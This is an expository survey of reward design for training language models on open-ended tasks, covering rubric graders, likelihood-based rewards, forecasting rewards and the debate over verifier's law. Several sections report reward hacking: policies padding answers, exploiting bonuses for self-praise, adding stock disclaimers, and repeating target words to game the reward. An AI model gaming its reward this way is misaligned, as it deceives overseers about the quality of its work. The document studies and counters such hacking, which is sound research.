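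One study tested what happens when the reward includes a bonus for an irrelevant feature. It used four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, making eight runs. Six ended in hacking, with the total reward rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the policy's score there from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the other two runs the policy never took up the feature, perhaps because it rarely produced that feature by chance.

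Hacking started as early as step 68, for phrases of blessing on HealthBench, and as late as step 478, for self-praise on the instruction-following data. It tended to start earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, as measured by an odds ratio (the odds of the feature in successful responses divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones). The ratio was a little over 0.5 in the two self-praise runs, where hacking started last, and about 1 in the run where it started first. This is probably because training towards good answers also spreads the features that come with them, so more responses receive the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

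Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs, and estimates when it became common. The best version's estimates differed from the reference starting point by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

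Hacking occurred in all six of these logs, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas real graders may have several that are harder to separate.

### A better score for a worse response

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward the wrong response. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare responses from the original medical policy and the one trained using the strong grader, on 500 prompts. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the same responses without it. The same models judged both times, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

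The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

According to the researchers, this happens because rubrics mostly reward the presence of content. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. In the dizziness example, a response could meet all four criteria, add six paragraphs about unlikely diseases, get several facts wrong, and still earn 14/14.

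The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. During training, the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety-disclaimer criteria, which a policy can meet by adding stock warnings.

This evidence is correlational. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its response tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria it met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. The researchers did not train a policy on a better-balanced rubric to see whether the decline would stop.

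The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims. A user who wanted a thorough answer might rate some of the longer responses higher, but the lower rating for factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste. The reversal was milder on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 and the judges without the rubric preferred the original policy in about 57% of non-tied comparisons.

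### Making up for a missed decision with easy points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and traced part of it to how most rubric rewards add up the criteria. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether a response gets the decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

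The incentive to game the reward was visible before training. The researchers edited the original policy's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main recommendation if it also named one more relevant item.

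Length alone did not explain the decline, since shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss without rewording the criteria, by sorting them into groups and giving credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it.

In the dizziness example, one group might contain advising the user to get urgent help (5 points) and not telling them to stop the medicine (4 points), and another might contain naming the two possible causes (3 points) and advising the user to stand up slowly (2 points). Under the ordinary sum, a response that meets only the first group and one that leaves out only urgent help both earn 9/14. With grouping, the first response still earns 9/14, but the second earns 5/14 because it gets no points for the first group.

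The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the response delays urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained policy's 54.1. Easy points in other groups can still make up for a failed group, because the reward adds up the groups.

The reversal doesn't happen in every field. For creative writing and dialogue, the two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy to the original. They disagreed on science.

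### Reducing grader error

The most direct remedy for false credit is a stronger grader. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger grader lowered the exploitation rate and reduced the drop in overall quality, as scored by judges without a rubric. On the judges' seven-point scale, the drop shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the trained policy was still worse than the original by this measure, because better grading cannot supply criteria missing from the rubric.

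A developer who can't afford a strong grader for every response can try to stop before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and measure how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

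gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because responses written with the rubric in view are less probable without it. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. With the weak grader, the gap levelled off or widened from around the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising.

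In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap is useful for finding a good checkpoint, although the gain was small.

The gap cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. It measures how much the policy's output differs from what the policy would write if it were following the rubric, so a policy that perfectly follows a bad rubric would have a gap of zero. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original policy.

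*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the grader's errors harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is left out.

Suppose one response leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of three. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 1.5 points over many steps. But the first lead is always either 3 or 0, while the second is usually in between, so their standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.87. Random omissions therefore make the reward for a single-criterion trick less steady than the reward for broad improvement. The paper offers this as a motivation for the method, not as a proven explanation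 of its results.

They trained 8-billion-parameter policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, graded responses against the rubrics of two separate benchmarks. False credit here means the share of criteria that the training grader accepted and the gold judge rejected.

| Benchmark and training reward | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | False credit, steps 400–600 |
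|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half omitted | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA, about half omitted | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Omitting criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the best checkpoint from ordinary training was better than the final policy trained with criteria omitted. Finding that checkpoint normally requires an expensive judge, though developers might be able to find it more cheaply using the self-internalization gap.

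Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. At 60%, the late score on HealthBench-Hard was 27.7, slightly worse than with the full rubric, perhaps because too little of each rubric remained. Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Leaving out similar criteria together raised the late scores by a further 0.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA.

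In *Rubric Dropout*, the best omission rate in each setting improved gold scores late in training for all three policy sizes tested, in both medicine and science, though nearly every result comes from a single training run. The method needs no extra grading, but it only hides existing criteria, so it can't penalize a fault the rubric doesn't cover.

### Filling in what the rubric leaves out

The simplest way to fix a known omission in a rubric is to add a criterion that covers it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this when training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Without the extra criteria, the model added stray text and long evaluations of its own answers, which misled the grader. Such criteria can also reduce false credit, because they penalize text that fools the grader. The full training method raised the model's score on a new benchmark by 6.7 points, but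 the evidence for the extra criteria alone is qualitative.

A developer can also look for omissions in a rubric before training. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If another model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris, so a response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checked the location.

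Graders choosing the better of two responses were 77.1% accurate with the revised rubrics, versus 70.1% with rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 72.8% when the trial responses weren't written to exploit the rubric, so the deliberate attacks seem to matter. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The method can fix only the weaknesses that the attacking model finds, and the policy may later learn to exploit others.

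Developers can therefore keep adding criteria while the policy trains. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. A model listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria, about eight per prompt. For example, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide might reward any mention of limewater turning milky. It would then give full marks to a response that added an irrelevant fact about solubility, and no credit for noting that the test is specific to carbon dioxide.

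The researchers prove a limit on the harm that omissions can do to a training update:

error in the update ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

G measures the typical size of the gradient of the response's log-probability, the direction in which training adjusts the policy's weights. The formula gives the worst case. A missing criterion does no harm if every response would get the same verdict on it, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses.

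Training with the new criteria gave a win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 46.4% for human-written rubrics alone. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Rezaei and colleagues also tried adding the same general requirements to every prompt. That raised the length-corrected win rate about as much but lowered the uncorrected one to 44.4%.

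*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train an agent that searches for sources and writes long reports. A model reads several of the agent's attempts and writes new criteria that reward good features the rubric misses and penalize faults in the attempts. For example, if the agent starts copying passages word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion can penalize this. Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training continued. People had written or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, so the benchmark scores are better evidence of quality than a rising training reward, but they may share its bias towards completeness.

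To limit the amount of grading, Shao and colleagues keep the new criteria on which the agent's attempts differ most. This could be risky if the rubric stopped changing. In *Rubric Dropout*, giving more weight to such criteria in a fixed rubric lowered the late-training HealthBench-Hard score from 28.2 to 27.0, possibly because the policy was learning to game these criteria. Replacing criteria as the policy changes may avoid this problem, but it makes rewards from different steps hard to compare, so developers need a fixed test to measure progress.

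When a task has a known answer, a developer can give rubric points only to responses that get it right. *LongTraceRL* (2026) does this when training a model to answer questions about long documents. When the researchers gave the points to every response instead, the combined reward was higher, but the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the policy shifted towards listing plausible names from the documents instead of answering the question. Limiting the points to correct answers ruled out that shortcut, but most open-ended requests have no correct answer to compare with.

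## Turning open-ended text into targets a model can be checked against

A rubric grader or holistic judge has to decide whether a new piece of text is good. A developer can avoid that decision by having the policy predict something instead, such as the next chapter of a novel, the next line of a textbook solution, or the winner of an election. The grader then only has to compare the prediction with what the author wrote or what happened.

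### Measuring how much reasoning helps to predict a text

A language model assigns a probability to every token of any text, including text it didn't write. A developer can therefore measure how probable a known text is after the context alone, and again after the context plus the policy's reasoning. For a text of n tokens, the average gain in log-probability is:

gain per token = (1/n) × Σ [log p(token | context, reasoning) − log p(token | context)]

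The model also uses the earlier tokens of the known text to compute each probability. Suppose the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a passage rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The average log probability then rises by ln(0.25 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.22 per token. Over 400 tokens the gain is about 89, which makes the whole passage roughly 10³⁹ times more probable. Researchers also express the change as perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean, which falls from 5 to 4, or by 20%.

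Such a reward does not measure how well the condolence letter would comfort the colleague. Suppose the known text is a real letter about the father's love of sailing. Reasoning that leads towards his garden gets a lower reward than reasoning that leads towards sailing, because it makes the real letter less probable, even if a letter about the garden would be just as comforting. If the real letter consists of stock phrases, a plan to use stock phrases is rewarded.

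### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, applied this idea to fiction. They collected 30 books published in or after 2024, to reduce the risk that the model had already read them, and took 1,004 training chapters from 22 of them. For each chapter, a 7-billion-parameter policy received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then wrote a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model measured how much the plan helped to predict the real chapter:

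improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100%

The reward was 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The 20% improvement in the example above would earn the full reward, but real improvements were far smaller. For science fiction in the test books, the average improvement was 0.68% before training and 1.68% after. An improvement of 1.68% would raise an average token probability of 0.20 to only about 0.203.

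The frozen model then wrote chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared those chapters with ones produced in other ways. The table shows how often they would prefer the trained planner's chapters, as estimated by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices.

| Compared with | Overall | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without a plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 81.2% |
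| Same model with an untrained planner | 64.7% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Model fine-tuned to imitate the chapters | 90.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% |

The comparison with the untrained planner best measures what the reward added, but each row is based on only 20 judgments, so a result of 64.7% could easily arise by chance. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline because it had overfitted the small dataset and repeated itself. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything a model wrote.

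Gurung and Lapata also tested their main assumption, that plans which make the real chapter more probable lead to better chapters. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between the improvement in the real chapter's probability and readers' preferences was 0.33. The reward is therefore somewhat informative about quality but leaves most of the variation in preferences unexplained.

### Short reference answers without a verifier

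The same measurement can replace a model verifier on questions with a reference answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, in which the policy writes its reasoning and the reward is the probability it then gives the reference answer. If only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward from an exact-match check over many answers sampled after the same reasoning. Training then has the same goal as with the check, but with less random variation.

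The VeriFree experiments used about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 59.8 before this training, 67.2 after training with VeriFree, and 65.9 after training with the model verifier from General-Reasoner. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods were level. VeriFree's clearer advantage is that it doesn't require a second model to run during training.

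The limit of seven tokens matters because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can wipe out the reward. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, but the averages are almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the ordinary average and subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning:

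reward = average token probability with reasoning − average token probability without it

Negative results become 0. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 77,000 questions outside maths, with no limit on answer length. The table compares this policy with others trained from the same base model. TheoremQA, one of the seven benchmarks in the average, tests whether a model can apply theorems to science problems.

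| Training reward | Average of seven benchmarks | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Rule check | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| Model verifier (General-Reasoner) | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| VeriFree, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 | 55.4 |

RLPR beats the rule check by only one point on average. How it combines token probabilities made a much larger difference. Replacing their average with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered the TheoremQA score to 33.5, below the untrained model's.

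Both methods compare the policy with a single reference answer, although other answers may also be correct. Zhou and colleagues added further correct answers to a maths dataset and found that results improved only slightly. But the added answers were different ways of writing the same result, such as 8/5 and 1.6. The test is therefore weak evidence about requests for advice, where two good answers may have nothing in common.

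### Reasoning before the next word

Every word in an ordinary document can serve as a target, even if the document contains no questions. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses academic papers, textbooks and web pages, and picks one token at random from each document. The model being trained reads the text before that token and writes out some reasoning. Its reward is the log-probability it then gives the real token, minus the log-probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without reasoning.

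RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on maths and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while continued ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. In another comparison, ordinary pretraining with the same compute and 35 times as much text scored 38.0, compared with 43.4 for RLP.

The lead from RLP can shrink with later training. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 61.3 with RLP and 42.8 without it, but this 18.5-point gap fell to 2.8 points after both versions went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Later training would therefore probably have produced much of the early gain anyway.

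*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward. The policy reasons, then predicts how the text continues. It receives 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a text on Coulomb's law begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with "size". A policy that predicted "magnitude" would receive 0, even though the sentence would mean the same thing.

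Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions, leaving out tokens that a small model found easy to predict. The trained model predicted the hardest remaining tokens with 23.8% accuracy, compared with 20.4% when the original model predicted them directly. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 68.9 to 71.1. It also stayed ahead after further training on questions with verifiable answers, scoring 58.3 against 52.7. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their data was mostly mathematical and that they started from a model that could already reason.

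Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training on the gain in log-probability scored 43.4, against 41.7 for the right-or-wrong mark, with the same amount of text, and 42.9 against 35.7 with the same computing power. This is probably because log-probability gives partial credit. Reasoning that raises the chance of "size" from 5% to 30% earns some reward even if the policy would still have predicted another word.

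Neither reward measures whether the text is worth predicting. In their survey of post-training, Wang and colleagues note that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. Predicting tokens by reasoning has the same problem, because a careless forum post and a careful proof both supply targets. Filtering out the easy tokens selects for difficulty rather than quality.

### Choosing a missing passage from a list

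A single token is a small target, but a longer passage has too many acceptable wordings to grade by exact match. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple choice instead. GPT-5 hides several consecutive reasoning steps in a text and writes plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained has to pick the original from nine options, and a rule check grades its choice.

One example uses a textbook explanation of why a copper sulphate solution turns dark blue when someone adds ammonia. In the hidden step, ammonia reacts with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. One of the wrong options replaces the hydroxide ions with oxide ions.

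Lu and colleagues produced more than 700,000 such tasks from material that developers of checkable datasets usually discard, including proofs from a maths forum, programming problems without tests, and textbook questions with long answers. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an existing set of checkable tasks until it stopped improving. They then continued training either on the old tasks alone or on the old and new tasks together.

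| Benchmarks | When progress stopped | More training on old tasks | Training with new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of six) | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Coding (average of six) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |

The scores for the new tasks were measured after 270 further steps and those for the old tasks after 156, so the runs aren't perfectly matched. The baseline is also weak, since almost any fresh data might help a model that has exhausted its training set. A comparison using a 1.5-billion-parameter model addresses both concerns. With equal compute, the new tasks raised science scores by 3.5 points and the old ones by 0.1. Fresh puzzles from hand-built generators helped greatly with maths but raised science scores by only 0.6 points, so the text itself seems to have supplied something the puzzles lacked.

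Most of these benchmarks aren't multiple choice, so the policy learned more than how to pick from a list. The evidence is weaker for cybersecurity, where the researchers made 180,000 tasks from web pages. The average over three benchmarks rose by 4.4 points, but most of that gain came from one multiple-choice test.

Writing is the main skill this target leaves out. A policy can recognize the right step of a proof among nine options without being able to produce it, and the reward doesn't require it to construct the rest of the argument. Lu and colleagues also tried having the policy write the missing passage, with a judge model comparing it to the original. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on over 83% of the maths tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch.

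### Forecasting events

An event can also settle an answer that no text contains yet. A developer might ask whether a central bank will raise interest rates by a certain date, give the policy only information from before that date, and score its forecast afterwards. A common formula is based on the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

reward = 1 − (forecast probability − outcome)²

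A forecast of 70% gets a reward of 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so training encourages the policy to report its uncertainty accurately. A right-or-wrong mark would give forecasts of 51% and 99% the same reward.

GRPO can undo this property. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%, and half of a group's responses forecast 30% while the other half forecast 1%. The 30% forecast gets an average reward of 0.79, and the 1% forecast gets 0.71. The 1% forecast scores slightly higher when the event doesn't happen and much lower when it does. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the advantages the same size in both cases. Because the 1% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, its average advantage is +0.4, while the 30% forecast's is −0.4. A developer can avoid this by subtracting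 the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

Forecasting questions have other problems as training data. Waiting for new events is slow, so developers usually prefer questions about past events, but the outcomes may appear in the policy's pretraining data. A search tool may also return an article written after the event. The choice of question can give away the answer if someone wrote the question because a surprising event had made the news. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since a well-reasoned 30% scores worse than a reckless 1% if the event doesn't happen.

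A forecasting reward also leaves out much of what people want from advice about the future. It doesn't depend on whether the explanation is sound, and questions such as whether a reform was wise never get a clear outcome. These limits follow from the scoring rule and the data, so they don't show how much practice at forecasting would improve a model.

### What a policy can still exploit

Fixed targets block some exploits that work on judges. An output containing only "Solution" fooled several model verifiers, but it gives no information about the next chapter of a novel. Self-praise in the output shouldn't make that chapter more probable either.

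A policy can still put a guess at the target into its reasoning. Dong and colleagues report that an earlier reward for helpful reasoning, from Zelikman and colleagues, tended to cause this. The policy can't see the next word, but writing "size" several times makes "size" a more probable continuation without explaining why it belongs there. Dong and colleagues argue that grading only the final prediction minimizes such hacking. This removes the reward for repetition itself, but the grade is still a partial verifier because it ignores the reasoning.

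Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the comparison copy of their policy lag behind, partly to reduce reward hacking. According to their formulas, the lag shouldn't matter, because the copy's score is the same for every piece of reasoning about a given token and cancels out when the update subtracts the average reward from each piece's reward.

The same cancellation limits what RLPR gains by subtracting the score an answer gets without reasoning. The subtraction affects the comparison within a group only when it produces negative values, which RLPR sets to 0. Removing the subtraction lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points, so giving unhelpful reasoning a reward of zero may be useful.

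Memorization is another risk when the policy's own probabilities supply the reward. VeriFree also trains the policy to produce the reference answer, in proportion to that answer's probability. If the policy sees the same question often enough, the answer may become probable regardless of the reasoning. Gurung and Lapata's frozen model can't learn the chapters this way. But their policy received a sketch of the whole story, derived from summaries of the finished book, so the results apply to writing from a detailed outline, not to inventing a plot.

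A model can guess the answers to multiple-choice tasks. When Lu and colleagues offered only three options, most of the maths tasks were too easy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because it tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine options, over 70% of the tasks produced a mix of right and wrong answers across 16 attempts, which the researchers take as a sign of useful difficulty. But random guessing would produce such a mix on about 85% of nine-option tasks. A mix gives training something to reward, but it doesn't show that the model is reasoning as intended.

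A policy might also learn to rule out the wrong options by recognizing GPT-5's writing, since GPT-5 wrote all of them and people wrote many of the original passages. This could happen even though the researchers asked for replacements of similar style and length. Giving the policy the options without the surrounding text would test for this, because any score well above 11% would have to come from the options alone.

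A likelihood reward can also favour plans that give only general advice about style. A plan that just calls for "vivid dialogue in the past tense" might make almost any chapter of a novel slightly more probable. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a term to Gurung and Lapata's reward that penalises a plan if it also raises the probability of a random chapter from another book. General style advice should then earn little, because it makes the random chapter more probable too.

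Two checks showed no sign that length was being rewarded. The chapters from Gurung and Lapata's trained planner averaged about 1,480 words, almost the same as those written without a plan. Yu and colleagues found that RLPR's reward had an average correlation of only −0.06 with response length, but they measured this on responses from a model that hadn't been trained with the reward. In their training runs with a smaller model, response length levelled off, which is more reassuring.

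### Wider coverage or a different task

VeriFree and RLPR still need a reference answer for each question, as a model verifier does. For tasks that already have reference answers, they use less compute than a model verifier and sometimes grade better.

The methods that predict tokens or hidden passages can use almost any document, which greatly increases the supply of training material. They don't grade the open-ended task that produced the document. Golden Goose uses proofs of the kind that DeepSeek left out of R1-Zero's training, but it checks whether the model chooses the right missing step. Training this way may make a policy better at writing proofs, though the maths benchmarks that improved mostly score final answers, so they can't show whether it did.

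Gurung and Lapata come closest to widening coverage, because their policy is trained on part of the real task and people judged the resulting chapters. But their reward measures how well a plan predicts one author's chapter, and it is only weakly linked to readers' preferences. Most of these methods gain coverage by replacing the original task with a checkable one. Researchers can learn whether this helps with the original task only by testing that task directly, for example by having mathematicians mark complete proofs from policies trained with and without the hidden-step tasks.

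## Whether AI gains will concentrate where answers are easy to check

Graders for open-ended work are easier to game than rule checks, and many of the ways to avoid using them replace the original task with a checkable one. AI might therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check. The best-known version of this idea is verifier's law, which the AI researcher Jason Wei described in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to the law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

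### Five conditions for easy checking

Wei starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku grid can take an hour to fill in but takes a minute to check. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. The table applies them to a program with a test suite, a condolence letter and a company's five-year strategy.

| Condition | Program with tests | Condolence letter | Company strategy |
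|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Only partly | Mostly, if the aim is profit |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | Yes | With a judge model | No, it takes years |
| Scalable: many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | With a judge model | No |
| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Fairly well | No | No, because luck affects profit |
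| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by tests passed | Yes, by rating | Yes, by profit |

The strategy has an objective result, but that result is slow to arrive, hard to collect at scale and noisy. A judge model can grade the letter quickly, but the grade may mean little. A better judge would solve only the letter's problem.

As evidence for the law, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But he also notes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore underrepresent the tasks on which AI might have failed, so AI's success on them is weaker evidence for the law than it seems.

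### Practice, attention and transfer

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei about progress on verifiable tasks, argued in June 2026 that easily repeated practice matters as much as checkability. One reason to agree is that the training algorithm, GRPO, needs several attempts at every prompt. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in all. A programming problem can start from the same state every time, but nobody can launch the same company 16 times in the same market and compare the profits. Wei's conditions cover the speed and scale of checking but not of making the attempts, which may take far more resources.

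Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that where models improve also depends on how much attention developers give a task in training, how much data is available and the task's economic value. Models can improve at different speeds on two tasks that are equally easy to check, because developers build training problems for the one that customers will pay for or that has more data.

The research organization Epoch AI found a possible example when it examined whether AI progress had accelerated. Three of its metrics, all concentrated on programming and maths, showed an acceleration. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although it is also easy to check: models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and a program scores the results. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up because developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on its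 setup, in which the model has no external tools. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration.

A third reply, which Amodei partly shares, is that skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to tasks that are harder to check. The controlled results described earlier are mixed. On benchmarks of user requests, maths training produced much of the gain that chat training did in Yin and colleagues' experiments, but DeepSeek-R1's first stage of reasoning training improved results little, and Pyatkin and colleagues' training on countable constraints made answers worse.

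Transfer therefore depends on what the two tasks share. Careful reasoning helps with both a proof and a medical question, while repeating a required word five times helps with neither. Benchmarks of user requests are also a limited test, because they measure answers that a judge model can compare in seconds and leave out work such as research or management that takes months.

### A lower level or slower growth

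In June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord objected to Anthropic treating all capabilities as following one curve. The disagreement affects forecasts more than descriptions of current models. People can agree that models are better at coding than at choosing a research direction and still disagree about whether that gap is narrowing, holding steady or widening.

Suppose the checkable tasks AI can complete double in length every 3.6 months and are now 32 times as long as the open-ended tasks it can complete, a difference of five doublings.

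| Doubling time for open-ended tasks | Time until they reach today's checkable level | Size of the gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 32 times |
| 7.2 months | 36 months | About 100 times |

In the first row, open-ended work follows the same curve as checkable tasks, a year and a half later. In the second, it follows a different curve, so a forecast based on checkable tasks becomes less accurate every month. A single measurement can't distinguish these cases because it would show the same gap in both.

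Transfer from checkable to open-ended work could produce either a fixed lag or a growing one. If every improvement in checkable work eventually carried over in full, open-ended work would lag by a fixed time. If only half of each doubling carried over, and nothing else improved open-ended work, its doubling time would be 7.2 months, twice as long as for checkable work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

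### Proofs that a program has checked

Results in mathematics from late 2026 are the best support for the optimistic half of verifier's law. In October, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, built around an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input.

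In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that had been open for decades. According to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

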